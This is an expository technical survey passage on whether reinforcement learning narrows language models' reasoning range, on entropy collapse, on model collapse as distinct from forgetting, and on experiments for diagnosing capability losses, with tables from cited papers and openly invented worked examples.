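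### Base models that overtake their successors

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models usually overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

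They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others, as well as on the easier MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

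Most of the pass@1 improvement came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained only 3.2 points at pass@1 on Omni-MATH and lost 4.4 at pass@256. The results are less uniform than the paper's claim that base models overtake RL-trained models on every benchmark. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, the models trained with each one slightly beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did on Omni-MATH.

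Comparing which problems each model solved shows the narrowing more directly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model missed but failed on four that the base model solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL-trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they report that the RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But they checked only two problems, and perplexity averages over the tokens in an answer. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive token with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.007 to the average loss, so a solution can have low perplexity and still depend on a step the base model would almost never generate.

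Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained methods that the smaller model might never have produced itself.

### Falling entropy

RL usually lowers the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The decline tends to reinforce itself, because a model that samples fewer alternatives has fewer of them rewarded.

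Whether a reward raises or lowers entropy depends on which token receives it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Raising the likelier token to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, while raising the other to 0.3 increases it to 0.61. A model mostly samples likely tokens, so those receive most of the rewards. This fits the finding in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that tokens with a positive advantage are the main cause of the decline in entropy. The paper also found that the decline depends on the variety of the training data, the algorithm's limit on each update, and how often the model learns from answers by an earlier version of itself.

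Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025) found an empirical relation between entropy and performance, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. With invented constants of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, performance is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. By the time the entropy has fallen to 0.1, the model has made most of the gains available to it. The relation is a fit to training runs, so it can't show that the fall in entropy causes the improvement.

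Low entropy explains only part of the narrower range. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, and only a few of those lead to another correct solution.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

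One objection to these results is that base models may be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times. The base model caught up when scored by ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

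They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.9, well above the 0.1 for faulty reasoning and the overall 0.26, so RL makes them more common. This argument concerns average success on the training problems, so it doesn't rule out the loss of a rare method. RL will also still reward faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained errors.

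Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions by hand. They looked at school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, where guessing matters more, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are too small to contradict the results of Wen and colleagues. But those results depend on using a fairly small model to judge solutions. If that model rejected valid but untidy solutions, it would probably lower the base model's score more than the RL-trained model's.

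Yue and colleagues also saw base models catch up on programming problems. Guessing is very unlikely to explain this, because a guessed program would rarely pass a full set of tests.

### Can RL extend the range?

Other RL runs on programming had the opposite result. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, with 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained model was ahead by about 10% at every k from 1 to 1,024. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a later model's lead on the 2025 AIME shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, but its lead on LiveCodeBench v6 was still 5% at k = 128. The paper attributes the difference to the small number of possible AIME answers.

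The amount and variety of training may help explain why these programming results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues cite a suggestion by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer, that earlier runs covered only one subject and ended before the models had really begun to explore. Liu and colleagues reported new patterns of reasoning, though they also acknowledged some loss at large k. More steps alone probably aren't enough, since pass@256 on Omni-MATH kept falling as Yue and colleagues continued to train on the same 2,000 problems. The starting point doesn't explain the difference, because the first AceReason model and one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested both started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

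*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can produce new solutions by making a model better at the individual steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly contain no success. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem it practically never solved. A curriculum applies the same idea by ordering training problems by difficulty, so that the model trains on problems it can already solve occasionally.

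The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. If a solution is new only when the base model gave it a probability of zero, RL could hardly ever produce one, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a more practical criterion, under which a model's range has grown if it can solve problems that it previously couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. The AceReason results suggest that RL can meet this criterion, though Yue and colleagues' results show that it often doesn't.

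### Keeping the gain without the narrowing

One experiment suggests that the gain in accuracy can be partly separated from the loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs the base model and the RL-trained model at every token. Where their most probable tokens differ, the hybrid uses the RL-trained model's token, and elsewhere it samples from the base model. Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL-trained model.

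| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Distinct openings in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% | 15.6 |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% | 3.2 |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% | 9.7 |

The RL-trained model's lead over the base model had disappeared by k = 256, as in most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. The hybrid kept nearly all of the improvement at pass@1 and solved more problems than the RL-trained model at k = 256. The hybrid's lead over the base model at k = 256 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of the answers and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5% of the problems at k = 256, so the benefit came from combining the models within an answer. A pair of larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, showed a similar pattern.

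Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL merely makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. They used a sampling method that approximately raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer six times as likely as another becomes about 1,300 times as likely. On MATH-500, this raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain. RL therefore does more than amplify common answers, but this experiment doesn't test the claim by Yue and colleagues that RL amplifies answers the base model already gets right.

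The scores depend only on final answers, so some of the successes at large k may be guesses. The hybrid's results are a reason to keep the base model's weights, but they can't show whether the RL-trained model still contains the rarer solutions, because the hybrid uses the base model for most of its tokens.

### How this narrowing compares with model collapse

In both processes, a model learns from its own output, so common answers supply most of the training data and rare ones can disappear. Under the filter formula, this effect can build up over repeated rounds of rejection sampling. If each new model reproduced its training data perfectly, an answer's probability after n rounds would be proportional to p(y) × r(y)ⁿ. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer by method A but only 90% of those by method B, perhaps because B's answers are harder to parse. After ten rounds, B's frequency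 relative to A's would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its starting value.

An important difference is that the reward adds outside information, just as a verifier does when it filters generated data. That is why pass@1 rises in these experiments even as the range of answers shrinks.

RL also keeps updating the same model, whereas in model collapse each new model may be trained only on the previous model's output. A method that has become rare under RL may still be in the weights, and a recovery test could show whether it is. Rejection sampling can resemble either process, depending on whether the developer restarts from the base weights each round.

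Some narrowing is also intended. Raising a model's success rate from 10% to 28% means giving less probability to other answers, most of them wrong. A user who asks a question once benefits from this even if a few rare solutions disappear. The loss matters more to someone who can check hundreds of attempts and needs only one success, such as when writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. It can also matter to a developer who plans further RL, because the next round of training has nothing to reward on a problem the model never solves anymore.

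## How can one tell which explanation fits a given loss?

No single test separates all the explanations for a drop in performance, but a developer can rule most of them out one at a time. The easiest tests should come first, partly because they can catch a scoring fault, which would distort every later result. The example below follows the model that fell from 300 to 285 correct answers after legal fine-tuning. All the numbers in it are invented.

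### A worked investigation

The developer starts by testing the base model again. It scores 298 this time, having lost 26 answers and gained 24. The tuned model lost 40 and gained 25, so only about 14 of its losses stand out from the noise floor. The developer then samples ten answers per question from each model. The averages are 300 and 285, more than three standard errors apart, so the drop is real. (Every later score in the investigation is also an average over ten answers.)

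The developer next checks the scoring and the prompt. Accepting correct answers in any form raises the base model's score to 301 and the tuned model's to 290, so formatting explains 4 of the 15 missing answers. Asking for written working raises both scores by 2, which leaves the gap at 11. The developer had sorted the questions by type beforehand, and long calculations account for 8 of the 11. The 20 questions that need an unusual method account for almost none, which is evidence against a loss of rare methods.

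Saved checkpoints show whether the loss is still changing. The score was 301 at the start, 268 at step 50, 285 at step 200 and 290 at step 400, where the run ended. The developer continues the same training to step 800, where the score is 289. Part of the early loss was therefore temporary, but more legal training is unlikely to recover the rest.

For a recovery test, the developer briefly retrains the tuned model on history questions whose answers set out every step of the reasoning. The base model gets the same retraining, and so does an early pre-training checkpoint that never learned much mathematics:

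| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 301 | 303 |
| Tuned model | 290 | 300 |
| Early checkpoint | 20 | 22 |

The gap shrinks from 11 to 3, and the remaining 3 could be noise. The history questions contain no mathematics, and the early checkpoint gained only 2 answers, though it is an imperfect control. So most of the missing ability was probably still in the tuned weights.

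To find out what hid the capability, the developer fine-tunes fresh copies of the base model, changing one property of the training data at a time and using several seeds for each version. The original legal answers were written by a model that kept them very short. Copies trained on short answers by human lawyers average 291, while copies trained on longer answers from the model that wrote the originals, with the reasoning written out, average 299. The loss therefore came mostly from the shortness of the answers and hardly at all from a model having written them. A habit of skipping steps would also explain why long calculations suffered most.

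### Separating forgetting from collapse

One round of training on new human-written data can cause forgetting but not model collapse, which requires training on a model's output. Collapse can occur when each generation is trained on the previous generation's output, but if every generation starts from the same base weights, forgetting can't build up from one generation's weights to the next. Each generation still undergoes one round of forgetting, so comparing later generations with the first is a better way to measure collapse than comparing them with the base model. Even this comparison may include some forgetting, because that round may do more damage in later generations if their training data have drifted further from what the base model would write.

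In a loop that continues from the last weights, both processes can contribute. To separate them, the developer needs another arm that continues for the same number of steps on new human data. Suppose the developer had kept the short legal answers and trained for five rounds. All the arms share a first round on human-written answers. These are invented scores on the mathematics test after the fifth round:

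| Data in rounds 2 to 5 | Restart from base weights | Continue from last weights |
|---|---|---|
| New human-written answers | 290 | 275 |
| Answers by the previous model | 284 | 262 |

One round of forgetting lowers the model's score from 301 to 290. Continuing on human data loses another 15 answers, which is accumulated forgetting. Training on the previous model's answers with restarts loses 6, which is damage passed through the data. These losses add up to 21, but continuing on generated answers loses 28. The extra 7 is an interaction, which could arise because a model damaged by continued training also generates worse data for the next round. Without the human-data arm, a developer might attribute all 28 to model collapse. Each arm needs several seeds because the interaction combines the noise of all four scores.

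### Restarting and continuing in published experiments

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, ran both kinds of loop, with and without restarts, on generated data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues used, for 50 generations on its own continuations of 1,000 passages of technical documentation. To measure variety, they had each generation answer a fixed set of prompts, converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and calculated how widely the answers spread in each of the 384 directions. The sum of the logarithms of these spreads fell by 151 with restarts (0.39 per direction) and by 1,537 without (4.0 per direction). The typical spread therefore shrank to about 67% of its original value with restarts and to about 2% without.

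Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the compounding effect of weight updates. However, the continuing model made 250 passes through training data, while each restarted model made only five. That many passes through small sets of human-written text might also reduce a model's variety, and the experiment included no comparison run on human-written text. The result also depends on the measure. A more conservative measure fell by 142 with restarts and by only 2 without them, although the continuing model's text did become more repetitive.

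*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) used the same comparison to study traits, such as superstitious optimism, in models that train on their own answers. They counted a trait as amplified if its score out of 100 rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later. This rarely happened when each cycle of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the initial model. In one set of runs that used free-form documents, it happened in 12 of 270. With direct preference optimization (DPO), traits reliably grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

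In the continuing runs, DPO's penalty measured the distance from the checkpoint that began the cycle, so the model could move a little further from the initial model each time. Continuing DPO on the original examples of the trait might have had the same effect, and an experimental arm that did this would show how much the model's own answers contributed. Small changes in the data also had large effects in these experiments, so comparing single runs could easily mislead. In one supervised setting, optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it, but had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when they started with 26.

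Other researchers have compared restarting with continuing because they wanted better models. *LLM2LLM* (2024) reports up to 9% higher accuracy from restarting, and suggests that continuing overfits the model to a small initial dataset. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that continued from an earlier round of fine-tuning reached only 96% of the performance of one that started from the base model. Overfitting can happen with human data too, so a human-data arm would help detect it. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) restarts from an identical base model at every step. If its models got worse, accumulated damage to the weights could not be the reason.

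### A study with a human-data arm

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, included all the experimental conditions needed to separate the two processes. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on short professional biographies. The human-written set had 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In the synthetic loops, the model wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one or by imitating three examples.

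The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU. To measure gender bias, they had the model choose a person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women. The bias gap is the root mean square of these differences over the 28 professions, in percentage points. Every loop began with one round on human biographies, so the fourth generation of a continuing loop has had five rounds of training and belongs beside five rounds on human data:

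| Training data | Weights | Rounds behind the final weights | MMLU | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0 | 44.4% | 10.3 |
| Human biographies | Continue | 5 | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| Continued human openings | Continue | 5 | 33.8% | 20.4 |
| Imitated examples | Continue | 5 | 26.9% | 13.9 |
| Continued human openings | Restart | 1 or 2 | 39.3% | 18.3 |
| Imitated examples | Restart | 1 or 2 | 39.4% | 19.7 |

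(The paper describes the restart point both as the base model and as the checkpoint after the human round, so the restarted models have had one or two rounds.)

Five rounds of training on human biographies lowered the MMLU score by 9.8 points, and the continuing loop with human openings lowered it by 10.6. About 93% of the loop's loss therefore also occurs without generated text and looks like ordinary forgetting. The continuing loop with imitated examples lowered the score by 17.5 points, so the generated data probably contributed there. One generation later, the score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

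The bias gap, by contrast, stayed between about 11 and 13 in the human arm but rose in the synthetic loops, even with restarts, so Proskurina and colleagues have good reason to attribute the rise to the generated data. But the gap didn't clearly keep growing over the generations. With human openings and restarts, it was already 17.5 in the first generation and 17.9 in the fifth. With imitated examples and restarts, it rose from 16.4 to 18.9.

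Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow while standard measures still look good. One such measure, perplexity on the text used for training in that round, is a poor guide to a model's general abilities. In the human arm, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 12.0 while the MMLU score fell by almost eight points.

The human arm is an imperfect control because it repeated the same biographies in every round, while the loops got new text. If repetition makes forgetting worse, fresh human biographies would have lowered the MMLU score less, and the generated text would account for more of the loss in the loops. The results also have no error bars, and some of the differences between men and women are unstable. For the profession "model", the difference changed from −21 to +24 points between two generations of one loop.

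*Beyond Human Data* (2023) also uses human data as a baseline, comparing PaLM 2 models trained on their own checked solutions to mathematics and programming problems with models trained on human-written ones. Such a baseline can isolate the effect of generated data only if both models get the same amount of training.

### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

Mixing in original data reduces forgetting by acting as replay, and reduces collapse by restoring rare items that a generated dataset has lost. So if the developer adds original data to the worst loop in the invented example and its score rises from 262 to 290, either effect could be responsible.

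A more selective change is more informative. New human-written legal answers contain no mathematics, so they can remove the damage that passes through the data without replaying the old skill. In the example, they raise the score from 262 to 275. Restarting from the base weights removes the accumulated forgetting and raises the score from 262 to 284. These gains of 13 and 22 add up to 35, although the loop lost only 28 answers. Each change also removes the part of the loss that comes from the two causes interacting, so the sum counts that part twice. The developer therefore can't use the gain from each remedy as a direct measure of how much its cause contributed.

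### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when the developer changes the test, the length of training or the number of generations. These are tendencies, and a real loss may have several causes:

| Explanation | Which items fail | More training steps | More generations | Recovery test | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Different items in each run | No steady trend | No steady trend | Nothing to recover | About the same |
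| Scoring fault | Answers in an unexpected form | Follows the change in format | Follows the change in format | Rescoring is enough | Seems lower at every k |
| Overwritten ability | Items that depend on the changed weights | Loss usually grows | Builds up only if weights carry over | Fails, and relearning is slow | Lower even at large k |
| Hidden ability | Often a whole format or type of task | Often an early, sudden loss | Needn't grow with restarts | Succeeds | Gap may shrink at large k |
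| Transient loss | Often a whole type of task | Falls, then rises | May return when the data change | May succeed at the low point | Falls, then rises |
| Model collapse | Rare items first | Depends more on the data than on the steps | Grows even with restarts | Succeeds only for what the weights still hold | Falls most at large k |
| Narrowing from self-training | Problems that need rare methods | Often grows | Often grows | Uncertain | Higher at k = 1, lower at large k |

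Recovery after model collapse depends on where the model learned the missing item. A restarted model begins with everything the base model learned in pre-training, so a little retraining may bring back a rare word learned then. If a fact appeared only in the original fine-tuning data and then dropped out of the generated text, a restarted model has never seen it and so cannot recover it.

A score can also improve over the generations while rare items disappear. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses this in linear regression, where each new model learns only from the previous model's predictions. Each step discards some noise, which reduces the error, and some of the real signal, which increases it. The total error can fall or rise, depending on which effect is larger. The paper calls this loss of signal "signal forgetting", but it happens between one model and the next, as in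 model collapse.

### Cases that remain ambiguous

Some losses fit more than one row of the table. Suppose a model stops using a rare method after one round of training on generated answers, fails in all 64 attempts, and doesn't recover after retraining. The training may have overwritten the method, or narrowed the model's answers so far that the method almost never appears. The developer could train another copy on human-written answers that also lack the method. If that copy loses it too, the loss didn't require generated answers, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the method is gone from the weights.

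A single round of pre-training on generated text is also hard to classify. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation with rephrased text, but patterns like those of model collapse with generated text in the style of textbooks. Whether the textbook result counts as collapse depends on whether the definition requires successive generations, which neither case involved. The style could also be responsible, since training on human-written textbooks might narrow a model in a similar way. Comparing models trained on generated and human-written textbooks would help, provided that people wrote the latter, which is hard to guarantee for text from the web.

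### What the tests cost

For the running example, with ten answers per question and three seeds per training condition, the costs would be roughly these:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Second run of the base model | 500 answers |
| Ten answers per question from both models | 10,000 answers |
| Lenient scoring | No new answers, but some reading by hand |
| One new prompt | 10,000 answers |
| Ten checkpoints | 50,000 answers, plus storage |
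| Recovery test on three models | 3 short training runs and about 20,000 answers |
| Two variations of the training data | 6 fine-tuning runs and 30,000 answers |
| Five-round comparison of restarting and continuing | 39 rounds of fine-tuning |

The last figure assumes that all the arms share the first round. The arm that restarts on human data needs no further training, because its first round already gives the expected result. The other three need four more rounds each, which makes 13 rounds per seed, including the shared one. The developer must also pay people to write new legal answers for every round of the human arm, which may cost more than the computing. Small models make the computing much cheaper. Proskurina and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on a single graphics processor, though a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

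A broader set of tests multiplies this work. Thede and colleagues ran every model through CapTrack three times, for a total of about 58,000 test items per model. Ten checkpoints would require about 580,000. A developer could test each checkpoint on a small set and save the full set for the final model.

The developer can often stop testing early. If lenient scoring had closed the whole gap in the running example, the developer would have had no reason to train another model.
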